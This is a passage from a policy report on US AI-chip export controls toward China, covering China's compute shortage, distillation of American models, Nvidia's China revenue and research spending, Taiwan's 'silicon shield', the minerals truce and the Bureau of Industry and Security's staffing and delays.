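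That comparison likely overstates the effect. Chinese companies were stockpiling in 2023, which pushed their share up, and American companies have since greatly increased their spending. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese developers, especially start-ups, to both the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

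The largest Chinese companies, though, seem to be limited more by chips than by money. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than $35 billion worth of Nvidia's weaker RTX cards, which suggests they would have bought better chips if they could. The controls also partly caused the low spending, since a company that can't get chips has less reason to build data centres.

Beijing's own restrictions make it harder to judge the effect of US controls in 2026. If 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, letting them in would have raised the computing power inside China by about 30% from its level at the end of 2025. The United States had licensed exports by then, so that part of the shortage was China's choice, though the earlier controls may have encouraged it.

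For the same reason, the looser American policy on the H200 has barely been tested. *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October would amount to about 90,000 chips.

The effect on Chinese models is hard to measure because the controls applied to every Chinese developer at once, leaving no similar group to compare them with. Comparing the years before and after a rule doesn't work well either, because companies stocked up before each deadline, bought the chips Nvidia designed to fit under the limits, and later rented or smuggled others. We can observe only the effect of controls with large gaps, so we can infer little about what stricter ones would do.

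Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

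"Much" may be too strong. Anthropic competes with these companies, and distillation doesn't explain how DeepSeek got so much out of its chips. Distillation does help explain why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in computing power. It also works best for a company that is behind, because someone else has to build the better model first.

Economists have measured the cost to American suppliers more directly. In a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that when Chinese companies came under export controls, their US suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what overall market movements would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and they became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls. The study covers export controls generally,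 so its results may not apply to Nvidia, which has had no trouble finding other buyers for its chips. It also didn't measure the effect on Chinese AI.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million model

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. It released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models cheaply and with inferior chips. Some also argued that the chip shortage had forced DeepSeek to become more efficient.

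DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Buying the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million, at $30,000 each, and DeepSeek had other chips. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s, which ChinaTalk points out were legal to buy until October 2022.

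The H800s were also legal until late 2023. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but not of how developers would fare under the stricter rules that followed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in January 2025 that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was about in line with the industry's normal progress. Amodei supports export controls and runs a competitor, but Raschka's measurements also put R1 behind by 130 days. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. If everyone becomes twice as efficient, a company with seven times as many chips as a rival still has seven times the effective computing power.

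DeepSeek also ran into trouble afterwards. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that its next model had been delayed and that Western hardware was still producing most of the text DeepSeek's models generated for users.

The argument that scarcity encouraged efficiency still has some merit. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around the H800's slow links, which they would have had little reason to do with H100s. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) argues that publishing models and code also helps Chinese companies stay close to the frontier despite having fewer chips, because they can build on one another's work.

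### Why test scores can hide a shortage

Even a large disadvantage in computing power causes a fairly short delay when the field is advancing quickly. The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that rate, a developer with one-seventh of the leader's computing power reaches any given amount about 17 months after the leader. If better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, which is a rough estimate, the delay in matching that result falls to about nine months. The measured lags are mostly even shorter, perhaps because of distillation and because American companies hold back their best models.

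A company can also protect its best model by giving up other uses of its chips. For example, if an American company had seven times as many chips as a Chinese one (an invented figure), both could still use the same number for their main training run.

| Chips | American company | Chinese company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Main training run | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Left for experiments and users | 650,000 | 50,000 |

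The two models might get similar scores, but the American company has 13 times as many chips left over. It can test many more ideas for its next model and serve many more customers.

*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing power. Lin's complaint about serving customers is about how the same shortage affects research. Nobody outside these companies knows how many experiments they have given up, so the loss to research could be large or small.

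But the shortage hasn't kept AI from ordinary Chinese users. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million users a month. ChinaTalk estimates that generating all the answers from Chinese AI services needs the equivalent of only 237,000 H100s running continuously, though it takes more chips in practice because demand has peaks and chips rarely run at full speed. Short chats take little computing power, but a coding agent that works for hours uses far more per customer, so start-ups that sell such agents are likely to feel the shortage first.

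Chinese companies can ease part of their chip shortage by publishing a model's parameters, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services now help Chinese models spread. A developer in Ohio can use Moonshot's Kimi K3 on American chips without using any of Moonshot's scarce supply, and no export control applies because the American chips never leave the country.

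But Moonshot may earn little from that customer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Low prices and weak demand for paid software in China explain some of that gap, but a company that has to turn away subscribers also loses revenue it could have spent on its next model.

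## Do the three goals conflict?

The goals sometimes conflict, and a shortage of AI chips makes the conflicts worse. Selling chips to China earns money for American companies but gives China more computing power, and when factories are full, it can leave American buyers with fewer chips. Moving production out of Taiwan makes the United States less vulnerable to a blockade, but many Taiwanese fear that it gives Americans less reason to defend the island. China can also respond to US controls by withholding minerals, which makes the controls more costly to enforce.

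### Do sales to China pay for the American lead?

Nvidia, some Trump officials and others who favour selling AI chips to China argue that the revenue pays for research that keeps American companies ahead. Jason Oxman, who leads a technology trade group, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that American chip companies spent about 20% of their revenue on research and made about three-quarters of their sales abroad in 2023.

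ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a study by a Washington think tank, estimates what American companies would lose if they could not sell any chips to China. They sold about $77 billion worth there in 2024. Losing all of those sales would cut their research budgets from $56 billion to about $43 billion, assuming they still spent 17.7% of their revenue on research. ITIF acknowledges that a total ban would go far beyond the current controls. In the study's mildest scenario, companies lose a tenth of their Chinese sales and cut research by about $1 billion.

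Nvidia's research spending has not risen and fallen in proportion to its revenue, as ITIF's model assumes research spending does. The table combines revenue from NVIDIA's *Segment Information* with research spending from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. The revenue figures cover all products, and Nvidia sorts customers by where they are headquartered.

| Financial year ending in January | Revenue from Chinese customers | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Research spending |
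| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |

In the last of these years, Nvidia's revenue from China fell by 21% and its research spending rose by 43%. The company also has ample cash for research. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than it spent on research in its entire 2026 financial year.

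Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China that quarter show the size of the trade-off. If Nvidia spends the same share of this revenue on research as it did of its 2026 revenue, the sales will fund about $200 million of research, or 1% of its annual research budget. The same $2.4 billion buys roughly 90,000 H200s, which would raise the computing power in China by 4% to 5%.

The revenue argument is stronger for companies that make chipmaking machines. Applied Materials made 37% of its sales in China in its 2024 financial year, and its profits are much smaller than Nvidia's. But advanced machines are the hardest thing for Chinese foundries to replace, so selling them does more to help China make its own chips than selling it chips does.

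### Can American sales keep China dependent?

The other argument for selling is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues that because chip companies have high fixed costs, a Chinese chipmaker that sells fewer chips has less money to spend on developing its next one.

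But Beijing does not intend to stay dependent on American chips. It has told state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips and has kept most H200s out. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark offended senior Chinese leaders and made regulators more inclined to discourage purchases of the H20. ITIF concedes that the United States cannot keep China dependent forever and argues only for prolonging the dependence.

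American chip sales to China wouldn't take business from Huawei yet, because Huawei lacks the memory to make enough chips to meet demand. If Alibaba buys 10,000 H200s, Huawei will probably sell the chips Alibaba would have bought to someone else. That would change only when Huawei's supply catches up with demand, perhaps around 2028. Chinese developers also haven't stopped using Nvidia's software, which they run on rented, smuggled and less powerful chips.

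Opponents of sales worry more about what China would do with the chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American advantage over China in computing power produced in 2026 to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because the estimate depends on Chinese demand and on how many developers switch to 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips handle much faster. Neither administration has proposed unrestricted exports, so this is a worst case.

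Jason Hsu may well be right that US chip controls can only delay China. In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes Real Battleground*, he calls chip denial "more like a speed bump than a roadblock". He also thinks China's main constraints are now electricity, data centres and the ability to put AI to use, but the evidence on computing power suggests otherwise, since China seems much shorter of AI chips than of buildings or power.

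The value of a delay depends on how fast AI will change. If AI systems will soon speed up AI research, a two-year American lead at that point could matter enormously. If the benefits of AI come slowly, as companies and armies learn to use it, market share over twenty years may matter more. Much of the argument over the H200 is a disagreement about which of these is more likely.

As a compromise, ITIF suggests that American companies wait six or 12 months after launching a chip before taking Chinese orders for it. This rule would be simple to administer and would give Nvidia no reason to design special chips for China. But even with a 12-month wait, Chinese companies would already be able to order the B200, and the rule would bring back the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

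### Chips for China and full factories

American AI companies cannot get all the chips they want, so a chip made for China may mean one fewer for them. According to IFP, this happens only if the Chinese and American chips need the same input, that input is scarce, and the supplier can sell it to American customers instead. IFP thought it highly likely that H200 production for China would meet all three conditions in 2026. CNAS (2026) adds that sales to China leave fewer chips for the American AI Exports Program, which is supposed to win over other countries.

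How much American buyers lose depends on which input is scarce. A wafer holds about sixty H200 processors but only about thirty B200s, which have two pieces each. The H200 has six stacks of HBM and the B200 has eight. The table shows what Nvidia could have made with the inputs for 90,000 new H200s, ignoring faulty chips.

| Scarce input | Amount in 90,000 H200s | B200s Nvidia could make with it | Computing power the B200s would have, compared with the H200s |
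| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor wafers | 1,500 | 45,000 | 1.1 times |
| HBM stacks | 540,000 | 67,500 | 1.7 times |

If memory is the bottleneck, American buyers lose more computing power than China gains. But the amounts are small. At $40,000 each, 67,500 B200s would be worth $2.7 billion, compared with the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data centre business took in during the October quarter. The loss would be far larger if sales to China grew. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put potential demand at $40 billion to $50 billion, about 17 to 21 times the quarter's licensed sales.

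Nvidia said in December 2025 that licensed H200 sales would not affect its ability to supply American customers, and BIS made this a condition of the licences. The claim could be true of chips Nvidia already had in stock, but it is harder to believe of large new orders, because Nvidia is reserving supplies far ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

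The shortage also weakens the argument that sales to China pay for research. If Nvidia's suppliers have no spare capacity, a chip sold in Shanghai replaces one sold in Texas, and total revenue hardly changes. If they do have spare capacity, the sale adds revenue without taking chips from American buyers. Sales to China therefore can't bring the full research benefit and cause the full loss of supply at the same time. The main exception, which TechInsights points out, is that extra Chinese demand could let Nvidia charge everyone more, in which case American AI companies would pay for part of the research.

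The supply condition also does not cover the more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered, because the cards need no licence. Cards of this kind normally use ordinary graphics memory, so they should not reduce the supply of HBM for American buyers. But if TSMC makes their processors on the same production lines as Nvidia's other chips, they will use far more wafers than 90,000 H200s.

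### Would moving factories leave Taiwan less safe?

Many Taiwanese call their chip industry a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison used as the title of a 2001 book. Some people mean that China will not attack because it would lose Taiwan's chips. Others mean that the United States will defend Taiwan to keep its access to them.

New factories in Arizona would hardly change what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, since it could not expect to buy their chips while fighting the United States. American export controls probably weaken this deterrent more. A Chinese company that already can't buy AI processors from TSMC loses less if TSMC stops making them, and every Chinese factory that replaces a Taiwanese supplier reduces the loss further. China would still lose a great deal, because it assembles much of the world's electronics and needs Taiwanese chips to do so. It is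 hard to know how much the prospect of that loss restrains Beijing. The Communist Party claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and its reasons are mainly political.

Many Taiwanese worry that the United States will be less willing to fight for Taiwan if it relies less on the island's chips. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then running for president, said he would commit to defending Taiwan only until the United States no longer needed its chips, which he hoped would be by 2028. The Stimson Center argues that such talk unsettles people in Taiwan and helps politicians there who say America can't be trusted. When TSMC announced another $100 billion investment in Arizona in March 2025, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused President Lai Ching-te's government of selling the company to Trump. Lai denied that Washington had pressured Taiwan and said the most advanced technology would stay on the island.

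Lutnick gave the strongest American reply in a September 2025 interview with NewsNation, when he said he had asked the Taiwanese how the United States could protect them if it had to fetch its chips from Taiwan first. A country that would run short of chips in the first months of a war has a reason to defend Taiwan, but also a reason to give in to a blockade. With more factories at home, an American president could sustain a longer confrontation. This is a good argument for some production in Arizona, but it is less useful for predicting what a president would do if America no longer needed Taiwan at all.

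That situation is a long way off. An earlier section roughly estimated that Arizona might supply 19% of the advanced TSMC wafers that American customers buy in 2030. The Stimson Center expects demand to grow so fast that the new American factories will not significantly reduce Taiwan's importance, and thinks the United States would need decades to match Taiwan's workforce and suppliers. The United States also has other reasons to care about Taiwan, such as its promises to Japan and the shipping lanes nearby. In 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, Congress passed the law that commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons.

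American officials' statements can probably do more harm at present than the factories they are building. A demand for 40% of Taiwan's production frightens Taiwanese voters immediately, while the factories take a decade to build.

### China's minerals and the trade truce

China responds to US controls by restricting exports of materials that American factories need. Gallium and germanium go into radar, power electronics, infrared lenses and fibre-optic cables. Rare earths go into strong magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines.

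| Date | US action | Chinese action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | wider limits on chipmaking machines and HBM | ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States |
| April 2025 | high tariffs on Chinese goods | export licences for seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Entity List extended to affiliates | much wider rare-earth controls, suspended in the truce |
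| August 2026 | several restrictions on Chinese companies | drone export controls, a security review of imported printers and six US organisations added to a countermeasure list |
| November 2026 | licences for large rentals of computing power abroad | threat of countermeasures, none so far |

China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports the August measures. They show that Beijing will retaliate during the truce, though it did not use its strongest measures.

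Rare earths give China much more leverage than gallium. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a total ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, a small amount for an economy that size. A shortage of rare-earth magnets helped close a Ford factory in Chicago for a week in May 2025. In July the administration allowed H20 sales again as part of an agreement over magnets.

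The November 2026 rule on renting computing power tested the truce. The Institute for Progress had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). On November 17, the day after the US announced the rule, China's commerce ministry said it departed from what the two presidents had agreed. The ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

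Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year, and Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump said they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside him (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

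Beijing then passed up an easy chance to retaliate. It extended its one-year suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026), when it could have let the suspension lapse on November 27 without announcing anything. The extension came on November 24, a day after BIS moved to put Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary on the Entity List. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on exports to American military users stays in force.

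Chinese researchers attribute this to patience. Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute under the commerce ministry, told reporters that different US agencies have "different practices" and that China still has many options. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing blames divisions inside the administration for the new controls and sees Trump as its best hope of stopping more. Xi also has little to gain from a trade war before the 2027 party congress. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, says Trump's support for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia reassured Beijing, though Zhao Minghao of Fudan University denies that the extension was a reward for that support.

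The truce limits some US controls, such as the suspended affiliates rule. But it did not prevent the rental rule or the Megaspeed listing, so Washington has not traded away all enforcement. Perhaps the administration avoids measures it has expressly promised to suspend but risks imposing others.

The truce expires on January 10, and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until February 17 to get licences, so BIS will be deciding how strictly to apply the rule while the two governments negotiate over extending the truce. American companies may also find compliance harder. On November 30 the administration warned them that recent moves by Beijing make it riskier to obey American law in China, according to PBS News' *Trump administration issues new warning to U.S. companies about risks in China* (2026).

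China's leverage should weaken with repeated use, because each time it cuts off mineral exports, it gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries. Opponents of US chip controls similarly argue that the controls give Huawei a reason to develop substitutes for American chips. Both countries' threats to cut off supply are most useful before the other side has built a substitute.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

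The supply dispute should be the easiest to settle. Nvidia and TSMC know how many wafers and memory stacks go into each product and which customers are waiting. BIS could ask for this information before granting a licence and then publish a summary.

Evidence could also settle much of the argument about research, because Nvidia's accounts already show how little of its research budget depends on China. Dependence is harder to measure. Researchers could track how many Chinese developers write software for Huawei's chips, but they could not easily separate the effect of US controls from that of Beijing's orders. Even with both sets of figures, officials would still have to decide how much military risk to accept for a larger market share, which is a question of values.

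The cost of losing China's minerals can also be roughly measured. How much a president should concede to avoid that cost can't be, because the choice affects different people. Car buyers would pay more if the US lost the minerals, while soldiers might face better Chinese weapons if it loosened chip controls to keep them.

Taiwan is the hardest case. The answer depends most on what Xi and an American president would decide in a crisis, and they may not know themselves. Even if everyone agreed on the odds, Americans would still disagree about whether to risk a war for 23 million people whose chips they no longer needed.

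## How well do policymakers understand the technology they regulate?

The officials who draft US chip rules mostly understand the technology. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few of these specialists, has lost many of them since the start of 2025, and depends on chip companies for much of what it knows. The senior officials who make the final decisions often describe chips inaccurately in public. But ignorance explains only a few of the failures of chip policy, because in most cases officials knew about a gap long before they closed it.

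### How many experts does BIS have?

BIS grew a great deal between 2013 and 2024, but almost none of the growth went to the unit that judges licence applications and writes rules. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that most of the new jobs were in enforcement and in a new office that looks for foreign threats in American networks and vehicles.

| | 2013 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions in licensing and rule-writing | 217 | 218 |
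| Positions in enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| All positions at BIS | 403 | 585 |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (in 2023) |

The BIS licensing unit had about 114 applications per position in 2013 and 174 a decade later, while the chips became harder to assess. BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016. Officials could not tell GAO what had become of it because the people who had worked on it had left.

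By April 2026 the unit had lost nearly a fifth of its employees, according to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Those who left included the director responsible for semiconductor licences and at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. Matt Borman, BIS's longtime expert on dual-use rules, was among the first to go, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. The bureau hoped to add 100 people by July, but a new engineer needs years to learn how companies get round a rule.

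Licensing has also slowed. The average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and blames the administration. Staff losses may have contributed, but a 43-day government shutdown also stopped work. Several people told Bloomberg that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors rarely did. Kessler is a trade lawyer, so this moved decisions away from the engineers. The person familiar with the bureau denied that closer control had caused a backlog.

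BIS has very few people abroad to check where chips go. A Senate report found that it had only 11 export control officers for the whole world, and too few China experts and Chinese speakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*. One officer covered Australia and all of South-East Asia, where most of the alleged smuggling took place, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Kessler (2026) told the House in July, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, that BIS had 25 officials abroad, and asked for money to raise the number to 65.

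BIS does not always keep track of the checks it orders. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024. BIS had left 99 of them open, including 23 that nobody had ever carried out. Managers learned this from the auditors. The 23 shipments were worth only $1.75 million, so the direct harm was probably small, but the bureau now relies on such checks to find out who is using goods worth billions of dollars.

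The departments that review licences also lack information. Staff at the Defense and Energy departments told GAO that BIS kept its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few of them could access. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying an application simply to start a formal dispute, which would get them the full file.

The CHIPS office, which negotiated the factory grants, hired mainly for financial skill. Its first director, Michael Schmidt, had run New York State's tax department, and its chief investment officer, Todd Fisher, came from the private equity firm KKR. Its chief economist, Dan Kim, came from SK Hynix, which later won a grant. These hires were sensible because the office had to judge whether companies were exaggerating their costs. The office lost much of its staff in early 2025, before most of the projects it funded were finished.

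### What companies and outside experts supply

BIS cannot write chip rules without talking to chip companies, because only they know what their next products will do and how a limit would affect them. For the 2022 and 2023 rules, officials consulted chip experts at the Energy Department, as well as individual companies and the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, whose members come from industry and government, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. They asked the committee how to minimize market disruption, a question on which companies have a legitimate view but also an obvious interest in the answer.

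BIS put these rules into effect before asking for public comments so that Chinese companies could not stock up first. This is sensible, but before the rules take effect, BIS hears only from the companies it chooses to consult, not from independent engineers.

Later comments mix lobbying with useful corrections. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's lobby group, went through the foundry rule provision by provision in *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025). After similar comments on the 2022 rule, BIS clarified how it classified some chipmaking machines. The association has also asked the Commerce Department to study how far foreign customers have "designed out" American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025). The association wants looser rules, but it's right that BIS should know this, and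 its members have the best data.

Lobbying does not always work. In December 2024, a coalition of technology companies sent the White House a letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), opposing the AI Diffusion Rule before it came out. The Biden administration published the rule anyway. Four months later the Trump administration dropped it, which suggests that the companies' influence depends heavily on whether officials already agree with them.

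Outside researchers supply evidence that neither BIS nor the companies have produced. TechInsights, for example, found TSMC's silicon in a Huawei processor. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI publish estimates of Chinese production in enough detail for others to check. These groups have interests too. SemiAnalysis, for instance, sells its research to investors and argues for tighter controls. But officials can compare the groups' work with what Nvidia tells them.

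### How long did known gaps stay open?

The table compares the date a gap was public knowledge with the date BIS acted. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the count starts from the first rule because it is unclear when outsiders began warning about the gap.

| Gap | Known since | BIS acted | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A slower link exempted a fast chip | November 2022, when Nvidia confirmed the A800 | October 2023 | 11 months |
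| No limit on memory speed, which allowed the H20 | November 2023 | April 2025 | 17 months |
| No country-wide limit on HBM | October 2022 | December 2024 | 26 months |
| Front companies could order AI chips from TSMC | October 2024 | January 2025 | 3 months |
| Chinese companies could rent chips abroad | October 2023, when BIS asked for comments on it | November 2026 | 37 months |

The chip-link gap is the best example of a technical misjudgement. Outsiders could not warn BIS about it beforehand because they had not seen the text. BIS may have believed, wrongly, that slow links would make a chip useless for training. Lobbying could also have contributed, since officials were asking companies how to limit disruption, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The 11-month delay probably had more to do with procedure and diplomacy. Six other departments reviewed the new rules, and in summer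 2023 the Biden administration was sending cabinet members to Beijing to repair relations.

BIS was slow to restrict Nvidia's H20 by choice, not because it didn't understand the chip. SemiAnalysis published the H20's specifications in November 2023 and pointed out that it would run large models faster than the H100. In December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to get under the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS took 16 months to restrict the H20, by which time she had left office. It could have acted sooner, because it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in August 2022 and eventually did for the H20. The Biden administration may have been reluctant to punish Nvidia for obeying a rule the administration had just written, or may have thought the chip did little harm.

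The reversal in July 2025 probably resulted from lobbying and diplomacy rather than ignorance of the technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump a few days earlier, and Lutnick said the decision was part of the deal over magnets. Both lobbying and diplomacy favored the reversal, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The HBM rules took the longest of those that needed foreign help. Because the 2022 controls concentrated on processors, Chinese firms could still acquire "massive volumes" of this memory, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Diplomacy explains part of the delay, since two of the three suppliers are South Korean and Washington would have preferred Seoul to act with it. BIS had published its earlier rules without warning to prevent stockpiling. This time, for reasons diplomacy doesn't explain, it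 gave sellers four weeks to comply, and Huawei's suppliers used them to stockpile HBM.

BIS took only three months to write the foundry rule after TechInsights' discovery. The drafters chose checks that foundries and packaging companies can carry out, which shows that they understood the industry. Formally rescinding the Diffusion Rule, on which the foundry rule partly depended, took 18 months even though it required no engineering, most likely because of staff losses and indecision about a replacement.

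BIS understood the problem with rentals by 2023 but doubted that it had the legal power to act. Cloud companies had a reason to oppose limits because they stood to lose customers.

Some of these gaps would have appeared no matter how much BIS knew. Once a limit is published, Nvidia's engineers know exactly what they may sell, and they can redesign a product faster than seven departments can agree on a rule. What a limit should measure also changes with the technology. Fast memory, for example, has become more valuable since 2023. A limit that was reasonable when BIS wrote it could therefore be too loose a year later.

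### What officials have said about chips

When the administration allowed the H20 back into China in July 2025, Lutnick said that Washington did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, but that "fourth best" was acceptable (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*). Whether the H20 was fourth best depends on how one ranks Nvidia's main data centre chips.

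| Rank | Arithmetic speed (TPP) | Memory speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B200 | B200 |
| 2 | H200 and H100 (equal) | H200 |
| 3 | | **H20** |
| 4 | A100 | H100 |
| 5 | **H20** | A100 |

Lutnick's ranking works as a list of products by age and price, but it doesn't describe what the H20 can do. The chip was worse at training than he said and better at answering questions. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip". "Deprecated" normally describes a product its maker advises against using, but Nvidia had launched the H20 only the year before and had billions of dollars' worth in stock.

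Opponents of the sale exaggerated in the other direction. In a letter to Lutnick three days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms anything Chinese chipmakers like Huawei can currently produce". The H20's memory was 25% faster than that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, but the 910C was more than five times as fast at arithmetic, with about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second against the H20's 148 trillion. Both sides either picked the measure that supported their case or did not realise that memory speed and arithmetic speed were separate measures.

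Officials have also underestimated what Chinese companies can make. In September 2023, weeks after Huawei released a phone with a 7nm chip from SMIC, Raimondo told a House committee that she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. Huawei went on to sell tens of millions of phones with SMIC's chips. The chip should not have been a surprise, because TechInsights had identified a 7nm-class product from SMIC in July 2022, before BIS issued its first rule. Raimondo would have been more honest to say that nobody outside SMIC knew whether it could make the chips at scale.

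In June 2025, Kessler estimated Huawei's AI chip output that year at no more than 200,000, a quarter of what outsiders think the company shipped. His estimate is harder to judge because he may have left out chips with TSMC's dies. If he did, he may have been right about China's own factories but given Congress a poor idea of how many chips Huawei could sell. A low figure also suited an administration that wanted to show the controls were working.

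In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent misstated his own government's policy. He said Trump had made it very clear that China "should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s", according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). Trump had personally announced sales of the H200, which is better than the H100, and BIS had licensed them. Bessent may have meant the whole generation that includes both chips, but that would be an odd slip, because his department was then writing a rule about them.

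### Who wrote the November 2026 rule?

Bessent made that remark while explaining why the government had not put Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, on the Entity List. He said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing it for months, but that only Commerce had the power to act (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

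That is only partly true. A committee from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to add, and BIS's regulations require only a majority vote. If the Treasury, State and Defense all wanted to list Megaspeed, they had three of the five votes. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so it can delay them. Warren had asked in July whether the committee was still meeting regularly.

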